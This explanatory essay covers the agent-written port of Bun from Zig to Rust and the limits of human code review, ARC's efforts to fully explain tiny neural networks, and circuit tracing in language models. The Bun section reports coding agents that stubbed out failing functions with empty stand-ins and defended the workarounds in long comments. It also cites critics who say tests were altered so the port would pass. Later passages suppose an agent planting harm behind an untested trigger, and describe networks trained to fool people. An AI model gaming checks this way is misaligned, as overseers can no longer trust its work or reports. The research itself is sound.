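Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they can run against either version. On Linux, 60,624 tests make nearly 1.4 million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do. Sumner reports that his team skipped or deleted none of them, and he checked that they were running. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who complained that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted.

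Tests cover only the cases that somebody included. The Rust compiler's guarantees hold on every input, but they cover only certain kinds of error. Programmers can also switch off some of these guarantees inside blocks marked "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, often because it calls libraries in C or C++.

The reviewing agents found some faults that the compiler had missed. In one file, the new code asked a C library to close a connection and then immediately released the memory that described it. The library closes the connection slightly later, so it would have used the memory after it was released, and then released it again. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner had told them to assume the code was wrong.

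Sumner spent most of his time supervising this process. When he told the agents to make the code compile, for example, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He also checked that the reviewers were catching differences from the Zig code. He read "a lot of the code" himself with the two versions side by side, but does not say how much he read.

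### The faults that got through

By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list and checked the result in a single statement. Rust leaves the matching statement out of the version that users run, so that version no longer added the file. The developers' own version kept the statement and worked correctly.

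Another fault cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The Zig code reserved space in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64, with a comment calling this a stand-in until a later phase. The tests had not revealed the fault, though a person who read the comment would probably have asked whether the later phase had happened. The smaller limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's built-in checks stopped the program there, before it could overwrite other memory.

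Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the differences that people noticed in the first eight weeks. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release.

Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code. Other users were still waiting on 27 July, when the developer Tom Lockwood, who was sceptical of the whole story, pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that Bun had had no stable release since 12 May. Changes proposed by Bun's bot and still awaiting a decision had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475.

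The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port. It also contained many new features, so checking the port doesn't explain the whole delay, but the 11 days cover only the time taken to produce code that passed the tests.

### A year of reading

How fast people can review code depends on the code and on what they are looking for. Suppose that a careful reader manages 300 lines an hour:

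535,496 ÷ 300 = 1,785 hours

At that rate, reading a program of Bun's original length once would take 223 eight-hour days, or roughly a working year. The million lines that Sumner merged would take nearly two years, or almost one year for someone who read twice as fast. Keeping up with the agents at their peak would have required 260 people reading at once.

If Sumner had read day and night for all 11 days, he would have covered less than 8% of the new code at this speed. Reading a sample is a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. It would take 34 hours to read a random 1% of the code. If each of the 19 regressions came from a single line, that sample would have about a 17% chance of including at least one of those lines.

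### A company that doubled its output

Bun is a single project with an unusually determined engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program.

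| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They are less sure of the exact size of this effect because developers chose when to start using AI.

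The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. When people did review a change, they were more likely than before to approve it without writing anything. They may have read the code carefully first, but there is no way to tell from the records.

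Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. But among the most heavily automated contributors, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell below 30%. Before coding agents came into use, it was already only about 50% for this category, so agents cannot fully explain the low rate.

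*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those from people.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's quality figures hardly changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

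This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large share of the new code had broken as soon as people used it, developers would have had to revert much more of it. But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The Bun port, for example, caused 19 regressions, which the team repaired without reverting the port, so a count of reverts would have missed them all.

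A flat revert rate doesn't show that checking is as good as it was, because some faults take years to cause trouble. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a fault that causes trouble within a week, and another 5% contain one that causes trouble in two years. If human reviewers used to catch half of the second group and nobody now reads the code, this year's revert rate won't change. It also wouldn't change if human reviewers had never caught many faults, or if AI reviewers were just as good at catching them.

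The company may also be more likely to label a change as AI-written if it is safe. The number of reverts can grow even when their share stays flat, and reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. Some studies they cite found that AI-written code brings technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and that developers rewrite agents' code more often. But a controlled experiment found no extra difficulty for developers who later extended code written with AI help.

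### When people can accept code they have not read

Premise B2 of the bounded-effort argument, that the work takes more hours than people have, no longer holds for writing a port like Bun's. It still holds for reading one, because half a million lines take about a year to read, whoever wrote them. The conclusion about checking can be wrong only if premise B3 is false, which it would be if tests, compilers and reviewing agents gave people good enough reasons to trust code they have not read.

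They gave Sumner fairly good reasons, mainly because he had the old program. Developers could run the Zig version on any input to find out what the Rust version should do, even if no test covered it. People had also relied on the tests before the port began, so the agents had not set their own standard of success. And because the structure stayed the same, the team's knowledge of the old code still applied. None of this amounts to a formal proof like seL4's, but Bun had never had one.

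A faithful port can also preserve errors in the reference code, as the copied filename mistake shows. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the quality of Bun's code had horrified his team, though he had fallen out with Sumner by the time he wrote this.

The old Zig program also becomes less useful as a guide to how the new one should behave as the new one changes, because it can't be used to check features it never had. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". One later release introduced a fault that stopped programs using a popular web framework from loading, according to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2.

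Sometimes another program can take its place. Bun is supposed to behave like Node.js, an older system for running JavaScript, and the August release passed 1,517 more of Node's own tests than its predecessor, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a tool for finding type errors that is a port of an existing one and passes all the standard tests for the task. Developers can accept features like these for much the same reasons as the original port.

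Most new software has no such reference. If agents write both the code and the tests from the same instructions, they may misread the instructions in the same way, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. Parnas had the same worry about missile-defence programmers and the people who built their simulators. So if people rely on tests instead of reading the code, somebody needs to read the tests. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects which merge some changes without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. The study suggests that projects skip review for the changes that seem least risky. This is sensible if people still read the program, but not if the tests are their main reason for trusting it.

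Using several reviewing agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of the faults, one fault in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same ones. Sumner's writers and reviewers were all Claude, and all 19 regressions got past them. Debate might make better use of a second system, but it still needs a judge who can settle the disputed point.

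The amount of checking a program needs also depends on what a fault would do. When Bun crashes, its users can report the problem or return to an older version, but a fault that lets an attacker steal passwords may cause harm before anyone notices it.

People have the strongest reason to read the code when the agents might be untrustworthy. An agent could write code that does harm only under a condition that no test meets, such as a particular date. A reader who compares a mechanical port with the original has a good chance of noticing a branch that the original lacks, but in new software the same branch could look like an ordinary feature.

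## Very small neural networks and the attempt to explain them fully

Anyone who distrusts the agents that ported Bun can read the code they write, but the agents run on neural networks, whose algorithms are learned rather than written by people. Some researchers try to work out the whole algorithm that a much smaller network has learned. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The Center, a non-profit AI safety organisation, believes that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. Despite a lot of work, it still can't explain another with 432, and the smallest GPT-2 is nearly 300,000 times as large as that one.

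### Addition on a circle

People had already explained much larger networks than these, at least in outline. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method used by a network trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network treats each number as an angle, as if the 113 numbers were evenly spaced around a circle. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and a full turn takes care of the return to 0. The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them by identities from school trigonometry, such as

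cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Such a term is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. If k is 1, the numbers next to the right answer still score 0.998. The network therefore adds up terms for several values of k, since a wrong answer that scores high for one value scores low for another.

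The researchers found these values of k in the parameters. The network still gave the right answers when they removed everything else from its output. This is good evidence that they found the main mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour the explanation accounts for.

### Measuring an explanation by a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proposed such a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used explanations of small networks to prove that the networks were accurate, and measured the length of each proof by the computation needed to check it.

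The main networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a network on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding of how the network works. A proof that involves no computation shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation of the network makes the proof much shorter without lowering the accuracy it guarantees too much.

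The Alignment Research Center (2024) says the network has one layer and one attention head, the part that sets how much weight each number in the list gets. Roughly, the head gives most of the weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. One of the proofs uses this to show that the worst cases are lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves about 64³ (262,144) combinations to check, and the reduction compared with checking every list grows quickly with the length of the list.

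Gross and his co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees. But the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below the true one. Each network's parameters followed a simple pattern only approximately, and the proofs had to allow for the deviations at every stage.

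Later work used the measure to test published explanations. Wilson Wu, Gross and others studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, and could not get a useful guarantee from the existing explanations. Their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Another group, which also included Gross, explained a missing step in how networks do modular addition. In some of those networks, each neuron in the middle layer contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and their sum approximates an integral that gives the required trigonometric result.

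### Estimates instead of proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out a thousand small errors, each of 0.01 in either direction. The proof must allow for a total error of 10, in case they all point the same way, even though the total will usually be around 0.3 if their directions are unrelated.

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the Center's own research as an attempt to combine formal verification with the study of networks' inner workings. In this research, an explanation only has to give a good estimate of the network's accuracy, without the certainty of a proof.

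The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition for. Roughly, it must come from reasoning about the network's structure, without assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose average output a crude analysis puts at 0, but which outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs somebody tries. A pollster would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those hundred inputs and keep 0 for the rest, so with a million possible inputs it would put the average at 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, there should be a reason, and a good explanation of the network would include it.

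This suits the Alignment Research Center's purpose, though it looks like a strange way to estimate an average. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that training optimises a network to look good to people, and may produce one that fools them. If it does, the network's good behaviour on a sample of inputs is weak evidence of how it will behave on the rest.

The Center tests a mechanistic estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling, and that this explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the network. If the network's accuracy were the only question, an explanation could just contain the answer, so the conjecture requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

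### Finding the second-largest number

The three AlgZoo networks that the Alignment Research Center analyses in detail all find the position of the second-largest number in a list. An ordinary program can do this in a line or two, so no minimal-program argument applies. The difficulty is explaining how these particular networks do it.

Each is a recurrent network, which reads the list one number at a time and keeps a small memory of d numbers, one for each of its neurons. At each step it computes

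new memory = ReLU(W × old memory + v × next number)

where W is a table of d × d parameters, v is a list of d parameters, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. After the last step, another table of n × d parameters turns the memory into n scores, one for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

| Hidden size d | List length n | Parameters | Accuracy |
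| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for lists of independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

### The ten-parameter network

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. The Center's analysis led it to a hand-built version of the network that is always right. In Python it looks like this:

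```
def scores(x0, x1):
    a, b = max(0, x0), max(0, -x0)
    a, b = max(0, b - a + x1), max(0, a - b - x1)
    return a - b, b - a
```

After the first number, a − b equals x0. After the second, a − b equals x1 − x0, so the first position gets the higher score exactly when x0 is smaller than x1.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The score for the second position minus the score for the first has the form

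a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. They do not depend on the exact inputs, only on which neurons are active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions, each with its own pair of values. In four of them, knowing which of the two coefficients is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The other two contain the line where x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048.

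That small difference is where the errors come from. The network changes its answer along a line whose slope is about 1 + 1/2048 instead of 1, which puts it off by an angle of about 1/4096 of a radian. It gives the wrong answer in two thin wedges, one at each end of the line, with a total angle of 1/2048 of a radian. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

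1 / (2π × 2048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, although the calculation never runs the network on an example. Sampling would find only about one error in every 13,000 runs, so estimating the rate to within about 10% would take roughly 1.3 million runs.

The Center also has a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. It adds up how unlikely the facts used in the explanation would be by chance and how surprising the network's accuracy remains once they are known. A fact with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of a quarter as 2. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits. The comparisons of coefficients in four regions add 4 more, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. Given these facts, the network's accuracy is no longer surprising, so the total is 40 bits.

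An explanation counts as full only if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. The Center thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But it has no exact figure for the optimisation, so it can't apply the test precisely.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Going through the regions one by one works for the ten-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. One of their estimates roughly matches the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network, but they learned enough to build an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

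In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 neurons can be active or inactive at each of ten steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable combinations. Most can't occur, but far too many remain to check individually, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

They found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. With the list 3, 5, 4, 7, they behave approximately like this:

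| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out one of the earlier numbers. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

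The researchers used this idea to design a network with 22 neurons and 726 parameters. It computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. It is more accurate than the network they were trying to explain, but also larger.

The trained network doesn't follow their design closely enough for the design to explain it. Five of its neurons have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The researchers could not match most of its neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. Even their account of the five is approximate, and the errors grow as they consider more complex neurons. Above all, they could not use what they knew to estimate the 95.3% accuracy well.

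The post ends with a challenge to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so the Center suggests adding noise to the parameters and checking the method's average error over many noisy versions. It would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks "a major research breakthrough".

### Progress since January

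Martin Keane, one of the readers who took up the post's challenge, found that the network is always right when eight of the ten numbers are 0 and only the largest two remain. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Keane also found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy, so the neurons with no obvious function are used. Once the pattern of active neurons is known, all the steps combine into a single linear calculation, which is much easier to study. But to meet the Center's standard, somebody would have to deduce those patterns from the parameters instead of observing them.

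In his 31 August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted. He recommended aiming first for estimates that match sampling, as a practical step towards complete understanding.

The Center has reached that target for some networks with random parameters. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks that pass their input through several layers of neurons in turn. Their method calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer, instead of running the network on examples.

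For example, suppose a neuron takes two independent inputs, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within about 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 runs. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the method also tracks how they vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

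On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, Wu and colleagues sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also proved that, for any fixed depth, their method needs fewer operations than sampling if the layers are wide enough and the estimate has to be precise enough. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method's programs often take longer to run than sampling, though nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

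These networks have 327,680 parameters, over 750 times as many as the AlgZoo network that nobody can explain. But random parameters contain no learned algorithm, and small effects in them tend to average out. Training can make specific combinations of neurons matter a great deal, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center also expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their parameters are random, because they use the same parameters at every step.

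The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the methods for random networks also get worse as the number of layers grows, and invites outsiders to improve them. The contest's second phase, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks are still random, and the contest page on AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

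### Knowing every rule

All 432 of the network's parameters are public, and processing a list takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand in a day. That person would know every rule the network follows but still not know why it is right 95% of the time.

*An Analogy for Interpretability* makes a similar point with chess. In principle, a very short program can play perfectly. It computes every possible continuation to the end of the game, then works backwards to find the best move at each point. Anyone can understand this method, but nobody can carry it out, because the number of sequences grows too quickly, from 20 possible first moves to 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. The essay argues that the giant tree of positions is really what beats the opponent, and that interpreting the program would require fitting the whole tree into one's head.

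That standard seems too strict. Someone who knows only the method can predict that the program will never do worse than perfect play allows, but not its next move or whether White can force a win. As with Antihydra's simple rule, a person can understand a program well enough to answer some questions about it but not others. The Center's test is useful because it is about a specific question, the network's average accuracy, and doesn't require anyone to foresee every answer.

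### A missing method or a limit of minds?

Failure to fully explain such a small network is discouraging for anyone who hopes to do the same for a large one. The Alignment Research Center points out that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a full explanation of a language model would presumably have to cover abilities like these.

But the whole problem may be that people lack a method for explaining these networks. Few people have worked on them, and the Center thinks the field has invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models. Some five-state Turing machines went unsolved for two decades before somebody found a proof. Nobody has shown that the 432-parameter network lacks an explanation people could follow, and the modular addition network is much larger yet uses a simple method.

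Some of the network's accuracy may also have no deeper explanation than the values that hundreds of parameters happened to take. The Alignment Research Center considers a program with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs. If only the first ten bits matter, there are 1,024 cases, and the difference from 50% may be pure chance. A good explanation would be that only ten bits matter, leaving the estimator to check the cases. People could similarly understand a network's main structure and leave the remaining details to a computer.

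The Center does not expect people to understand most neural networks fully. It thinks explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so it wants an algorithm to find and use them. Success would give people better predictions but not much insight. Relying on such an algorithm would be like relying on a proof checker, but with less assurance, because an estimate can be wrong even if the algorithm makes no mistake.

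Even this may not be feasible for some programs. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, studying them would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by following a network throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. But it says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

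*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the Center's executive director, gives rough odds. The director thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations in principle, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

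Showing that a system is safe may not require explaining it fully. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three separate things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the system's structure that the three failures are independent can multiply the probabilities and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while estimating the probability of catastrophe directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸. Most of the system can remain unexplained, but the failures must actually be independent. If all three had a common cause, the real probability could be as high as one in a million.

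A good estimate of average accuracy may not be enough. A network that is right on 95.3% of random lists may fail on one particular kind of list that comes up too rarely to noticeably change the average. The Center's work on random networks is more encouraging. In some tests, its estimates were within 30% for events a hundred times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation. Extending such estimates to a trained network would be valuable even if nobody could say what each neuron does.

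## Circuits in large language models

Nobody has fully explained the AlgZoo network with 432 parameters, but researchers can trace parts of the computation in language models that people use every day, because this is a narrower goal. They look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that produces one kind of behaviour, and often explain only how the model produced a single answer.

### From neurons to features

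A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons processes the information at each position. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to explain a model one neuron at a time. The usual theory is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

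Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by building a more readable copy of the model:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks. Its units, called features, carry a penalty for being active, so only about a hundred are active at each position.
2. They label the features by reading passages in which each one is active and deciding what the passages have in common.
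3. For a chosen prompt, they put the features in place of the neurons and copy the attention patterns from the original model. Wherever the features get the neurons' output wrong, they add a correction.
4. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
5. They delete the parts with the least influence on the answer and group similar features together.
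6. They change some of these features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of an arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "capital" feature with activity 3 and weight 1 contributes 3. If a correction contributes another 1, the total is 6, and the sixth that comes from the correction is unexplained.

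The corrections make the copy's output identical to the original's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. The last step matters for this reason.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

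The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but there were also direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Change | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
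| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The Texas step therefore affects the answer, but the test doesn't show that the graph includes everything else that affects it.

The method also showed that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. When it was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", its features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

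### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps on a smaller model with 18 layers. Without corrections, the readable copy chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. In one example graph, features accounted for 80% of the inputs to other parts, weighted by importance, and corrections accounted for the rest. But they could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. Gaps build up along a path, so if two steps are each 80% explained, only 64% of the path is explained. Deleting the minor parts typically makes a graph ten times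 smaller but loses another 20% of the explained behaviour.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature for that option was active, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Haiku also refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the graph on the scrambled words was a correction, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. This gap is worrying because people who attack a model tend to use unusual prompts.

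According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained reader can usually get the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, though testing that picture can take longer. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, 1,000 short prompts would take one person 250 eight-hour days, and if the success rate held, about 250 of the prompts would yield a satisfying account. More people can now share the work, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing models whose parameters are public. But current models often produce thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, far more text than these short prompts contain.

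### The words a model is ready to say

A newer method does without the graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate the activity in a layer into a list of words. They first calculate how a small change in that activity would affect the model's final layer, at the same position t and at every later position t′, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

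J = average of ∂(final layer at t′) / ∂(this layer at t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the activity by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging separates the tokens the model is generally ready to output from those it is about to output in one context. The method is called the Jacobian lens because J is a table of derivatives known as a Jacobian.

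Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In its middle layers the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. They tried such swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed to match the new intermediate word 70% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

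Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the representation of "spider" already contains some "8". They swapped the answers themselves and found that swaps of intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it has the number.

The part of the model's activity that the lens picks out accounts for at most 10% of the variation, but some abilities depend on it heavily. While Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part of its activity. The model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must have been outside the part they had changed.

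Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who explained the modular addition networks, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. He and two junior colleagues reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of their own mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, which did not confirm the explanation.

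Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm, and the lens does only the first. A reader who sees the word "spider" can tell that the model has identified the animal, but not how it did so or how it gets from there to 8. The lens also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single token.

### Networks trained to be readable

The graphs and the lens are used on models that have already been trained. Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a network's parameters to be zero, which leaves few connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text about equally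 well.

Each circuit could do its task without the rest of the network, and removing only the circuit made the network much worse at the task. These tests are more direct than tests of an attribution graph, because the circuit consists of the network's own parts instead of features from a copy.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single parameters. In an ordinary network, one parameter can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so it may have no short description. The study covered a sparse network trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary network trained on simple stories, and, for further comparison, the ordinary model Pythia-70m. A parameter counted as interpretable only if it passed two complementary checks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in the sparse networks passed both, far more than in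 the ordinary ones.

As with AlgZoo, a person could know what every parameter does and still not know why the network works. Sparse networks also lose some of the ability to model language. Gao and colleagues hope to use them to study existing models, so they train "bridges" that translate between a sparse network's activity and an ordinary network's. The bridges will help only if the two networks compute in similar ways.

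### Would the whole program be readable?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has considered rewriting a human-level network as pseudocode, an informal program for people to read. If the network were trained only for capability, he guesses that the pseudocode would have so many modules and interactions between them that no person or team could understand it. He compares it to spaghetti code, a program whose parts are hopelessly tangled.

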